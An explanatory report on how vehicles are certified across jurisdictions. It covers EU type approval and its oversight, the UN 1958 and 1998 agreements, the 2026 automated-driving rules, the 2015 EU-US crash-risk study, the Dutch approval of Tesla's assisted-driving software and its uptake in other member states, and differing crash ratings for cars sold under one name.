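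Suppose one update rearranges the music player's menu and another makes the lane-keeping system steer more sharply. If the first touches nothing else, the maker can record its assessment and send it out. The second affects steering, so the maker must go to the authority before release. The authority may ask for new steering tests and extend the approval, or require a new one. After the extension or new approval, the maker changes the R79SWIN.

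Steering software can keep the same number after a small correction that needs neither an extension of its approval nor a new approval, so authorities don't have to process every minor fix. Two cars with the same number therefore have software covered by the same approval, but their code may differ.

The maker also has a good deal of discretion, because it decides first whether an update affects an approval. If it wrongly concludes that an update doesn't affect the steering, the authority may learn of the mistake only from an audit, a market test or an accident. The records should at least show which cars received the update and why the maker thought it harmless.

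### Who chooses and pays the testers

A maker chooses its approval authority and, in practice, usually also picks and pays the technical service that tests its cars. A technical service that finds too many faults may lose the maker's next model to a competitor. An authority that earns fees from approvals has a similar reason to be lenient. After investigators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in 2015, the European Commission proposed ending direct payments from makers to technical services. Under the regulation that followed in 2018, makers still pay the approval fees, and the main safeguards are closer supervision of technical services and more tests by other parties.

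Under European Union rules, technical services must be free of financial pressure that could influence their results. When an authority itself assesses a new technical service, experts from the Commission and at least two other member states take part. The Commission also audits the approval authorities, normally once every five years, and examines a random sample of their approvals. But its visit to an authority's premises can last no more than three days, a short time to judge an office that may have issued thousands of certificates.

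Each country must also test vehicles already on the market. Every year it must run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered the year before, and never fewer than five. A country that registered 2 million would have to run at least 50 tests, including at least ten on emissions. The people who run the tests must work independently of those who grant approvals, even if both belong to the same organisation.

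The Commission also runs its own tests, and cannot use the technical service that did the original approval test. Makers must give the Commission the settings needed to reproduce that test, and must share such data with qualified outside groups. The regulation bans designs that change a car's behaviour during testing to hide a failure in normal use. The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

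These reforms make leniency riskier, since a second laboratory may now find what the first one overlooked. But the incentive to be lenient remains, because carmakers can still choose which authority approves their cars. Fifty tests a year also cannot cover every model on sale in a large country, so authorities have to choose which cars to test based on complaints, outside test results and the likely danger. Cars with a fault that none of these reveals could stay on the road for years.

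## Harmonized rules for countries that certify cars differently

The United States uses self-certification for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, writes safety standards, and each maker declares that its own cars meet them. NHTSA does not approve designs before sale, but it checks afterwards by testing cars, investigating defects and ordering recalls.

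No official settles doubtful cases in advance, so a maker must be able to work out for itself whether a car passes. US law therefore requires the standards to be objective and measurable. A standard can require a car to stop from a certain speed within a certain distance, but it cannot simply require good brakes.

The United States probably stays out of the 1958 Agreement mainly because it would have to accept foreign authorities' certificates under any regulation it applied, whereas its own law makes the manufacturer certify that the car meets American standards. The usual explanation is that the treaty is about recognizing approvals and the United States issues none. That cannot be the whole reason, because a member can decline every regulation, and Australia belongs to the Agreement without issuing type approvals, as its delegate noted in a meeting reported in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

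### The 1998 Agreement

A second treaty lets countries write car rules together without recognizing each other's approvals. The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) now has 40 parties, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and China. They agree on global technical regulations, common texts that each country can put into its own law and enforce in its own way.

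A working party reviews existing rules on the subject and drafts the text, and the treaty's executive committee then votes on it. A single objection from a party present can block it. Any party that votes in favour must submit the text to its domestic rule-making process and try to decide quickly. It can decline to adopt the text, but must explain why. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress annually. Some parties have neglected these reports, according to UNECE meeting records.

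A country that adopts the text can later amend or repeal it, and can keep stricter rules of its own. Some regulations offer several levels of stringency, and the country chooses one. It can also let in products that meet the text without making the text compulsory.

The treaty can therefore harmonize definitions, test methods and performance limits, so makers don't have to design a car around two incompatible tests. But countries can still differ in who checks the results, when the rule takes effect and whether they have the rule at all. For example, the parties agreed on a global regulation on pedestrian safety in 2008. The EU has long had such requirements, but NHTSA did not propose a matching American standard until September 2024.

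### Two texts for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. The rules come in two forms so that countries can use them however they certify cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported them. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to make them work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

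| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vehicles | Cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers | Passenger and goods vehicles |
| What happens after the vote | Takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object | Each country decides whether to put it into its own law |
| Who judges the maker's evidence | An approval authority, before sale | Depends on national law |
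| Effect in other countries | Those applying the regulation must generally accept the approval | None |

Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Regulation 185 and the global text have nearly the same technical requirements. The main difference is that Regulation 185 also sets out how a maker applies for approval and how an authority grants it. The drafters removed a reference to an "approval authority" from the global text because some countries using it will not have one.

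### What the maker has to show

Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless taxi for city streets with speed limits of up to 50 kilometres an hour, in any weather except snow. These restrictions are part of the taxi's operational design domain, the conditions in which its driving system is meant to work. The company must describe them in detail under either text.

It also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from early development until the last taxi is retired. Auditors examine these procedures, which concern the company more than the vehicle. One procedure might specify who can delay a release after a near miss in testing.

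For the taxi itself, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. One claim might be that the taxi reacts in time when a child runs out between parked cars. To support it, the company would present test results and argue that the tests resemble the streets where the taxi will work. Together, the claims must show that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

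The evidence comes from three kinds of test. In simulation, engineers can vary the child's speed and the position of the parked cars thousands of times, but they must show the simulator is realistic enough for the results to count. On a test track, they can repeat a dangerous situation with a dummy. Trials on public roads expose the taxi to situations nobody thought to simulate. Assessors can then run their own tests. Draft guidance summarised by UNECE (2026) lets them test at or beyond the limits of the design domain, so they could check what the taxi does when snow begins to fall.

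Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor them, report serious events quickly and send regular reports on wider trends. The vehicles must also record safety data. If the reports reveal a danger missing from the safety case, the company must deal with it.

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach makes sense because city driving is too varied for any fixed set of tests to cover, and a company could tune its software to pass tests it knew in advance. But the result then depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

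### Unsettled points, including mutual recognition

The rules leave much of the detail to a guidance document, which cannot add new obligations. UNECE's working party was due to consider a revised draft in September 2026.

In a proposal recorded in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom suggested that makers explain how they interpret "competent and careful", taking national differences into account. A maker could compare its system with a model of a good driver or with a list of good driving behaviours. For tests of how the system copes with a failure or hands over control, the European Commission proposed removing advice on sample sizes and asking makers to justify their choice of scenarios instead. Such flexibility suits products as different as a motorway lorry and a city taxi, but it allows two authorities to accept very different amounts of evidence.

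Mutual recognition is harder for a safety case than for a seat belt. Two competent laboratories that pull on the same belt should get almost the same result, but two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. The evidence may also depend on the place. A safety case based on driving in Amsterdam provides little evidence of how safely a taxi would drive in Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left and the road signs are different.

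At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country may therefore have to rely on a judgement that it lacks the expertise to check.

UNECE's drafting group lists a review of the mutual recognition provisions as future work, along with software updates and remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a stuck vehicle. UNECE expects at least two rounds of amendments to both texts.

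Countries using the global regulation may diverge further. China's delegate said in January that her country's regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions. A carmaker that met the common text would still have to meet China's additional provisions.

### Safety cases under self-certification

In the United States, the global regulation has no force until NHTSA or Congress acts on it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each party is expected to start work on incorporating some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, although the text may influence American rules in other ways.

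American carmakers supported the global regulation but doubted that it fits self-certification. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, told NHTSA that nobody has defined a "competent and careful" driver in measurable terms, so a company cannot certify that its system matches one. It also objected to the rule that an automated system "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can become obscured and other road users can behave unpredictably. The regulation also requires the system to obey local traffic law, but the association considers it impracticable to regulate different software versions for every American jurisdiction, because traffic rules are too detailed and change too often.

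It objects more broadly that safety management systems and safety cases regulate how a company works, while American safety standards regulate how a vehicle performs. It suggests putting requirements for procedures and documents in separate regulations.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries that under self-certification a maker could write its own safety case, judge it sufficient and start selling the vehicle. It therefore wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess the safety case independently. It also wants companies to report how far their vehicles have driven in automated mode, because ten crashes are a far higher rate over a thousand miles than over a million.

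The carmakers are right that the judgement stays just as subjective under outside review, but a reviewer can still notice missing evidence or an unrealistic simulation, and has less reason than the maker to overlook them. Self-certification works best when anyone can repeat the test and get the same answer. A safety case can't be checked this way, so the argument for outside review is stronger here than it is for brakes.

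### Comparing crashes in European and American cars

Two countries can instead open their markets by keeping their own rules and accepting cars built to either set. This would be easier to defend if both sets made cars equally safe. During trade talks between the EU and the United States in the 2010s, an American carmakers' association paid for a study of whether they did. The University of Michigan led it with the Swedish research centre SAFER and institutes in France and Britain.

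Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, separated the risk of injury in a given crash from the mix of crashes in each place. They could not simply compare injury rates, because Americans and Europeans drive on different roads and have different kinds of crashes.

The researchers used detailed investigations of crashes in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, plus a smaller sample from several EU countries. They included only cars from model year 2003 onwards, front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, and crashes in which somebody was hurt. For each group of cars, they built a statistical model to estimate an occupant's chance of serious injury or death. For front and side crashes, the model accounted for factors such as the impact's severity and direction and the occupant's age and seat belt use. They then applied both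 models to the same sets of crashes, as if each crash had happened once in an EU-standard car and once in a US-standard one.

The table shows the predicted risk of serious injury or death, in per cent. A negative difference means the predicted risk is lower in EU-standard cars. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Crashes | EU-standard cars | US-standard cars | Difference (points) | 95 per cent interval |
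|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, in the EU | 5.2 | 6.5 | −1.3 | −8.4 to +5.9 |
| Rollovers, in the EU | 10 | 6.7 | +3.6 | −5.5 to +12.8 |
| Rollovers, in the United States | 13 | 7.1 | +5.7 | −6.4 to +17.9 |

For front and side crashes in the United States, the best estimate was a difference of −1.2 points, so EU-standard cars seemed to protect people better in these crashes. The gap was widest at high speeds and for people without seat belts. US-standard cars seemed to protect people better in rollovers.

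The researchers also looked at two features meant to prevent crashes. To study headlamps, they compared pedestrian deaths in the weeks around the clock changes, when the same hour switches between light and dark. The extra danger of darkness was about a third lower in the United States, perhaps because American headlamps light up pedestrians better, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison also didn't account for glare. The European mirror design seemed better. The United States requires a flat mirror on the driver's side, while the EU allows a curved one, which shows more of the next lane. Lane-change crashes towards the driver's side, relative to those towards the passenger's side, were 24 per cent more common in the United States than in Portugal and the United Kingdom, the only European countries with usable data.

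### Why the study did not settle equivalence

All three intervals in the table include zero, but the data are also compatible with a large advantage for either side. As with the retention tests described earlier, this is not evidence of equivalence.

Other parts of the analysis suggested that the cars do differ. In the models for front and side crashes, 9 of the 18 coefficients relating risk to factors such as age and speed differed significantly between the two groups. Flannagan and colleagues also compared how well the data supported gaps of various sizes. For front and side crashes, some gap in favour of EU-standard cars fitted the data better than no gap. For rollovers, the evidence strongly favoured US-standard cars.

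Even a clear difference would not prove that regulation caused it. Standards set only a minimum, and one group of buyers may choose cars that exceed it by more. Consumer crash ratings, which differ between the two markets, also influence design. Americans drive more SUVs and pickup trucks. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, may have been more common in one group of cars. Oddly, in EU-standard cars, a side impact seemed no more dangerous to the person sitting next to it than to the person on the far side. The researchers called for more work on whether flaws in the data had produced such patterns.

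Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. If the better protection in front and side crashes exactly offset the worse protection in rollovers, the two sets of rules would be equally safe overall, but each would protect some people less well than the other. If both markets accepted both kinds of car, makers could sell whichever was cheaper to build, and nothing would ensure that buyers got the stronger protections from both sets of rules.

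Recognizing individual standards would avoid some of this problem. The *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, describes two studies published by the European Commission, one on seat-belt anchorages and the other on lights and mirrors. The studies identified some standards that the two sides could treat as equivalent and others that they could not. Recognizing standards one by one takes longer than accepting whole cars, but regulators can examine each difference before they accept it.

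### The EU-US statement of August 2025

The trade talks behind the 2015 study ended without an agreement. In August 2025 the EU and the United States returned to the idea, saying in a joint statement on trade that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. They did not specify in the statement which standards this would cover or how regulators would judge equivalence.

Carmakers have an interest in such a deal because testing a model under both systems and redesigning parts of it for each market is expensive, and negotiating common rules item by item can take years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also hopes for some form of reciprocity on automated driving between countries that use the 1958 and 1998 Agreements. It suggests that NHTSA could assess vehicles through a voluntary standard or its existing crash-rating programme, which would give other countries an official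 assessment to rely on.

European safety groups had already objected to accepting American standards. ETSC cites the 2015 study as showing that a typical EU car on American roads was 33 per cent safer in front and side crashes, although the study gave a wide range around that estimate. A stronger objection concerns pedestrians. Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety* points out that the EU has regulated the shape and stiffness of car fronts to protect them since the mid-2000s, while the United States had no such requirement. The EU also requires cars to have a system that can call emergency services automatically after a crash.

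The injury models in the 2015 study covered only people inside the cars, so the study doesn't address the objection about pedestrians. Even if it had shown that occupants were equally safe, a European pedestrian might still be in more danger from a car built to American rules.

The joint statement did not change the law on either side. The EU would still have to allow cars onto its market without its usual approval, and the United States would still have to accept cars that their makers had not certified to American standards. It is unclear how far officials have got with either change.

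## Tesla's driver-assistance software in Europe

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and country roads as well as motorways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and remains legally responsible. Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, but has sold it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving since October 2026. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve it.

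This case is closer to certifying a regional AI model than most car approvals are. The system's behaviour comes largely from training. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes a single end-to-end system without separate functions for each driving task. Tesla can change the system's behaviour overnight through a software update. Europe also gets its own version, which RDW calls "NOT comparable" to the American one.

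### Article 39 and technology that the rules do not fit

EU rules let carmakers sell systems that steer, as long as drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Authorities can also approve hands-free systems for motorways. Tesla's system goes further by allowing hands-free driving on other roads. It can also match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. According to Traficom, it needed some further exemptions only because the rules were written for systems that each handle a separate function.

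Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) provides a route for such technology:

1. The maker explains why its technology conflicts with the existing rules. It must supply test results proving that the technology is at least as safe and clean as those rules require.
2. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It sends the file to the European Commission and the other member states.
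3. Any other member state can accept the provisional approval for its own territory by notifying that authority in writing, but none has to.
4. The Commission drafts a decision for the whole EU, and representatives of the member states vote on it in a committee. Approval needs 55 per cent of the states, which means 15 of the 27, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

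An EU-wide approval lasts at least three years, and the Commission can limit the number of vehicles it covers. The Commission must start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years in Tesla's case, after which any carmaker could use the same technology. A vote on one company's product therefore also affects what the ordinary rules will allow.

If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Countries that accepted the approval can still register cars that were built under it before it ends. This suits a car built with a new kind of headlamp, but it is less clear what would happen to software that Tesla has already sent to customers' cars.

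Tesla is not the first to use this route. Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways.

### What RDW tested and what Tesla supplied

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. After Dutch politicians questioned the approval in June, RDW described the evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What RDW has published |
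|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 test runs, and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads | RDW | Totals and a general description of the conditions |
| 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system | Mostly Tesla, it seems | The total distance |
| Data from recent Teslas without the system, for comparison | Tesla | A description of the comparison, without the results |
| About 24 million km driven in the Netherlands between April and June | Nearly 40,000 cars in ordinary use | The distance, and a statement that there were no "relevant incidents" |

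RDW does not say who drove the 1.8 million kilometres. It is very unlikely to have driven most of them in its own 3,000 hours of testing, because that would require an average speed of more than 300 kilometres an hour. RDW says that it checked how Tesla collected the data and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It has not published the test results or the analysis because, it says, manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval.

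The 24 million kilometres driven since approval are encouraging but too few to show much about rare, serious crashes. Western Europe has very roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres driven. At that rate, ordinary drivers would also cover 24 million kilometres without a death almost nine times out of ten. Even for more common incidents, having none over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 8 million kilometres. RDW also does not define a "relevant" incident.

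Tesla has made much bolder claims. After the Dutch approval, it sent regulators across Europe a study comparing Teslas driven by its own professional drivers using FSD with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too little distance to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering and honking instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the method for a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), and all said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Honking is a poor sign of danger, though hard braking may be a reasonable one, and trained drivers know the system better than most owners do.

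RDW's comparison with recent Teslas was fairer in one respect, because those cars have much the same brakes and crash-avoidance equipment as the cars with FSD. But the FSD cars were test vehicles, so their drivers may have been unusually skilled. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and pointed to its own independent tests.

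### Pressure on the reviewer

Emails that Reuters obtained show how Tesla tried to reduce the scope of those tests. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes an April 2025 dispute over RDW's €365,000 bill for five months of work. Tesla threatened to withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest ways the authority could reduce its effort.

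Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". That reply is worrying because every update can change how the product behaves.

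Five experts on regulating automated vehicles told Reuters that the exchanges raised doubts about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that talking to a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not make it less independent or thorough. A long review does require a lot of contact, but the emails show Tesla using its bill to press for a lighter review. They do not prove that RDW missed a fault.

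### Which American evidence counts

If the European and American versions are not comparable, American results cannot simply be applied to the European one. Yet Tesla has relied on American results in Europe, telling regulators that cars using FSD travel over seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). Researchers objected that the comparison was invalid even for the United States.

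The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, uses American evidence for the opposite purpose. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites two investigations by the American car regulator, one into cars that ran red lights and the other into whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras and warns the driver. ETSC accepts that the American and European versions differ but considers the findings directly relevant.

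RDW says that cars in Europe run different software with different functions, but it has not published a list of the differences. Two versions of a learned system may share most of their training, and therefore some of their faults, even if one has stricter speed limits or warnings. The most direct way to check for shared faults would be to test both versions in the same scenarios, including red lights and low sun, and compare what they do. Neither Tesla nor RDW appears to have published such a comparison.

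### Countries that accepted the approval and countries that waited

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reports that Lithuania was the first country to accept the Dutch approval and that Estonia followed by the end of May. Belgium and Denmark had joined them by 12 June. EVMagz reports that Danish officials had earlier shared reservations with their Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian colleagues about the system's name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads. Latvia accepted the approval in October, and so did Croatia, although it had questioned the speed settings. By early December about a dozen member states, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. Italy was the most populous.

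Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research, as Article 39 allows, so these decisions are not a dozen independent tests. If RDW overlooked something, each country that relied on its file could have overlooked it too.

Finland waited, and Traficom explained why in unusual detail. In June it said that its overall view of the system was positive and that the software often made safer decisions than a person would. Its main concern was whether a driver could correct the software's mistake in time. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first move them back, perhaps while the wheel is turning, and some Teslas have an oddly shaped wheel that is harder to grip. There may be little time for this on a slippery road at high speed.

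Traficom also asked about overtaking. Tesla warns in its manual that the system works less well on roads with sharp curves, but the software will still overtake on two-way roads where bends and hills can hide oncoming traffic. Such roads are common in Finland. Traficom noted that a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations missing from its training. It also considered how well the system would work as cars age, since Tesla's maintenance programme does not include regular inspections.

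These questions concern local roads and drivers, so good results on Dutch roads would not fully answer them. RDW tested in extreme weather, but the Netherlands has few roads like a winding Finnish highway in January.

Germany and France also withheld support, mainly because of concerns about speeding. France, which was also worried about driver monitoring, first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced in September that it would run its own tests. The two countries' positions mattered more than those of smaller states because the EU-wide vote takes population into account, and together they have about a third of the EU's people.

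### A lower speed margin and a new name

The version that RDW approved in April let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit the car detected, or 75 kilometres an hour on a street with a limit of 50. Tesla argued that it needed a wide margin because the system sometimes misreads the limit and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that the margin gave drivers flexibility, but pointed out that it also allowed deliberate speeding.

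Germany's transport ministry negotiated with Tesla in September. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed the software could exceed the speed limit by at most 10 per cent, which would allow 55 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry accepted this because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic to flow. Tesla also offered to change the software's name, which the ministry considered misleading. Germany then backed EU-wide approval, though it had not accepted the Dutch approval for its own roads.

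RDW approved the changes in early November. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reports that the margin now also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. The new name appears on the car's display and in the manual. Tesla has also made other changes. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, and that the car warns inattentive drivers sooner.

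RDW decided that the November changes did not require it to amend the approval, because the original conditions still applied. It informed the nine other countries that had accepted the approval by then. The decision seems reasonable for a tighter speed limit and a new name. But those countries had accepted a system with a 50 per cent margin, and RDW alone judged whether the change mattered to the approval. They would depend even more on its judgement for a less obvious change, such as retraining the software.

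### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

ETSC sent RDW nine questions on 16 April, six days after the approval. It asked for public evidence that the system makes roads safer, and for details of how the car monitors the driver, such as what the system does if the driver is holding a phone. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system in other EU countries and at night.

RDW has answered some of this publicly. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and can take the wheel immediately. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW also requires Tesla to report on the system's safety every month instead of once a year.

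The two organisations disagree partly because they compare the system with different things. Article 39 requires it to be at least as safe as the existing rules demand. RDW compared it with other driver-assistance systems and concluded that it met this requirement. In April RDW called it "safer" than those systems, but by June it claimed only that it was at least as safe. ETSC asks whether the system prevents crashes that compulsory equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, does not. A system could satisfy Article 39 without doing so. ETSC cites American research that found little evidence of this benefit for driver assistance in general.

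ETSC also worries that drivers will trust the system more as they get used to it. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to national ministers, ETSC notes that American crash investigators linked overreliance on driver assistance to two fatal crashes, and asks how RDW assessed this risk over months of ordinary use. In its June explanation, RDW stresses "continuous and strict" driver monitoring but does not describe a long-term study. Better monitoring should reduce the danger, but a driver who is watching the road can still be slow to notice that the car is making a mistake.

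ETSC's other main complaint is about procedure. The committee meets in private, so safety groups have no formal chance to question the evidence, even though its decision could change the rules for every carmaker. ETSC asked the Commission to hold public discussions first and call a vote only after reaching consensus. Public discussions would give outsiders a say, but waiting for consensus could delay a useful technology indefinitely. Publishing a fuller summary of the test results would partly address the objection and take much less time.

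### The vote planned for December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the committee had discussed the system at two meetings but had not voted. The Commission postponed the committee's next meeting from 1 to 15 December, and the agenda lists a possible vote for the first time. Jakobi reports that the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. He also cites a Commission letter indicating that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

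France announced on 4 December that it would vote to authorise Tesla's assisted-driving system at EU level, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France and a prompt response to French drivers' feedback. A favourable EU vote would allow Tesla to offer the system in every member state, including those that had chosen to wait.

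### Recognition without a shared test

When a country accepts a Dutch approval for a seat belt, it has already agreed to the test the belt must pass. For Tesla's system, the member states had agreed only that it should be at least as safe as the existing rules require. They had not agreed which roads to test it on, how many kilometres were enough, or how quickly a driver should be able to take back control, so accepting the approval meant trusting RDW's choices on these points as well as its measurements.

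Countries with doubts could still bargain, and the bargaining improved the product. Germany negotiated a lower speed margin, and drivers in Lithuania got it too, although Lithuania had already accepted the higher one. But the best-known concessions concern things that are easy to see and specify. Two governments can agree on a 10 per cent margin without agreeing on how to measure the safety of the whole system. Whether a driver can grab a moving steering wheel on ice is much harder to negotiate, because there is no agreed test or pass mark.

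## Cars sold under one name with unequal safety

An agreed crash test protects buyers only if their country requires it and the car they buy matches the one tested. Neither condition is certain when a maker sells one model in many countries. Most of the evidence comes from independent programmes that crash cars and publish star ratings.

### How star ratings differ from legal approval

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) rates how well a car protects people, usually in harsher tests than the law requires. Unlike an approval authority, it cannot keep a car off the market, so it relies on buyers to avoid cars that do badly. *Safety gains aren't global* (2013), from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, describes Latin NCAP's frontal test, in which a car hits a deformable barrier at 64 kilometres an hour. The usual legal test, UN Regulation No. 94, uses a similar barrier at 56 kilometres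 an hour, so the same car carries about 31 per cent more energy in the rating test.

The programmes choose their cars differently. Latin NCAP tests the version with the least safety equipment. Global NCAP, a British charity that tests cars sold in Africa, appears to pick the most popular version. According to Euro NCAP's own rules (Euro NCAP, 2019), each member sponsors at least one test a year, but carmakers often sponsor tests too, so that the result comes out when they launch the car.

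Each programme also has its own tests and its own rules for awarding stars. The Indian-made Suzuki Fronx earned five stars in Southeast Asia and four in Japan, RushLane reports. In December 2025 the Australian and New Zealand programme, ANCAP, gave it one star. ANCAP (2025) recorded an excessive load on the rear passenger's chest, and a rear seat belt came loose in the same crash. It is unclear whether the cars tested by the three programmes had the same equipment, so the gap may come from the cars, the tests or both.

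Euro NCAP (2025) warns that its ratings may not apply to cars outside Europe, "even when sold under an identical name". In February 2026 Global NCAP criticised the Chinese maker Chery for citing other markets' ratings in South Africa, where its Tiggo 7 Pro had earned two stars.

### The Tsuru and the Versa

In October 2016 three of these organisations crashed a Nissan Tsuru sold in Mexico into a Nissan Versa sold in the United States. Nissan built both cars in Mexico. They met head-on at a combined speed of 129 kilometres an hour, with half of each car's front overlapping the other's. Global NCAP's *Nissan Finally Take Zero Star Tsuru Out Of Production Following NCAP Campaign* reports that the Tsuru had no airbags, that its main structures failed and that its driver would probably have died. The Versa performed well. Latin NCAP had given the Tsuru zero stars three years earlier, while the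 Versa had IIHS's top grade.

The test compared two different models rather than two versions of one, though it is often presented as one company's double standard. Fox News' *Crash test illustrates USA vs Mexico safety standards* reports that the Tsuru was essentially an early-1990s design and cost $7,500, while the Versa cost $12,000. Mexicans who could afford a Versa could buy one, since Nissan (2016) listed it among the cars it would recommend to Tsuru customers. The crash shows how little protection the law allowed in a car Nissan sold to Mexicans who could not afford a Versa.

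Nissan had answered earlier criticism by saying that the Tsuru "meets the safety regulations in the markets where it is sold" and by defending it as cheap, dependable transport. The car did meet those regulations, but Fox News notes that Mexico required little more than brakes, tyres and mirrors.

Latin NCAP linked the Tsuru to more than 4,000 deaths in Mexico between 2007 and 2012. The Tsuru was one of the country's most common cars and was popular with taxi drivers, who cover long distances, so the figure does not show how many people a better car would have saved. The day before the crash test, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru by May 2017. Latin NCAP credited its own campaign for the decision, but Mexico had also published stricter equipment rules that year, and such an old design would have struggled to meet them.

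### One model with different equipment

Two recent cases come closer to a comparison of like with like.

| Car and market | Programme and year | Airbags in the basic version | Adult protection score | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën Basalt, India | Bharat NCAP, 2024 | 6 | 26.19 of 32 (82%) | 4 |
| Citroën Basalt, Brazil | Latin NCAP, 2025 | 4 | 39% | 0 |
| Toyota Corolla Cross, Australia | ANCAP, 2022 | Includes curtain airbags | 85% | 5 |
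| Toyota Corolla Cross, South Africa | Global NCAP, 2026 | 5, without curtain airbags | 29.27 of 34 (86%) | 2 for adults |

Stellantis, which owns Citroën, makes the Basalt in both India and Brazil. The Brazilian car is not available with side airbags for the head. Global NCAP's *Hyundai joins the five star club with the Tucson* (2025) also reports that its structure was unstable, with a reinforcement on the driver's side only, and that a passenger seat-belt tensioner did not work as expected. Latin NCAP did not crash the Indian car, so it is not clear whether the Indian car's structure is better. The gap in stars is also partly due to scoring, because Latin NCAP gives credit for crash-avoidance technology that the Basalt does not have.

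Stellantis' *Citroën Basalt Earns 4-Star rating in Bharat Ncap Safety Tests* (2024) presented the Indian result as proof of the company's commitment to safety. In a statement published by Car Blog India, the company argued more generally that it aims for affordable cars that meet regulations and that there is "no single way to measure vehicle safety". That is a fair warning about comparing star ratings, but it does not explain why the Brazilian car has two fewer airbags than the Indian one.

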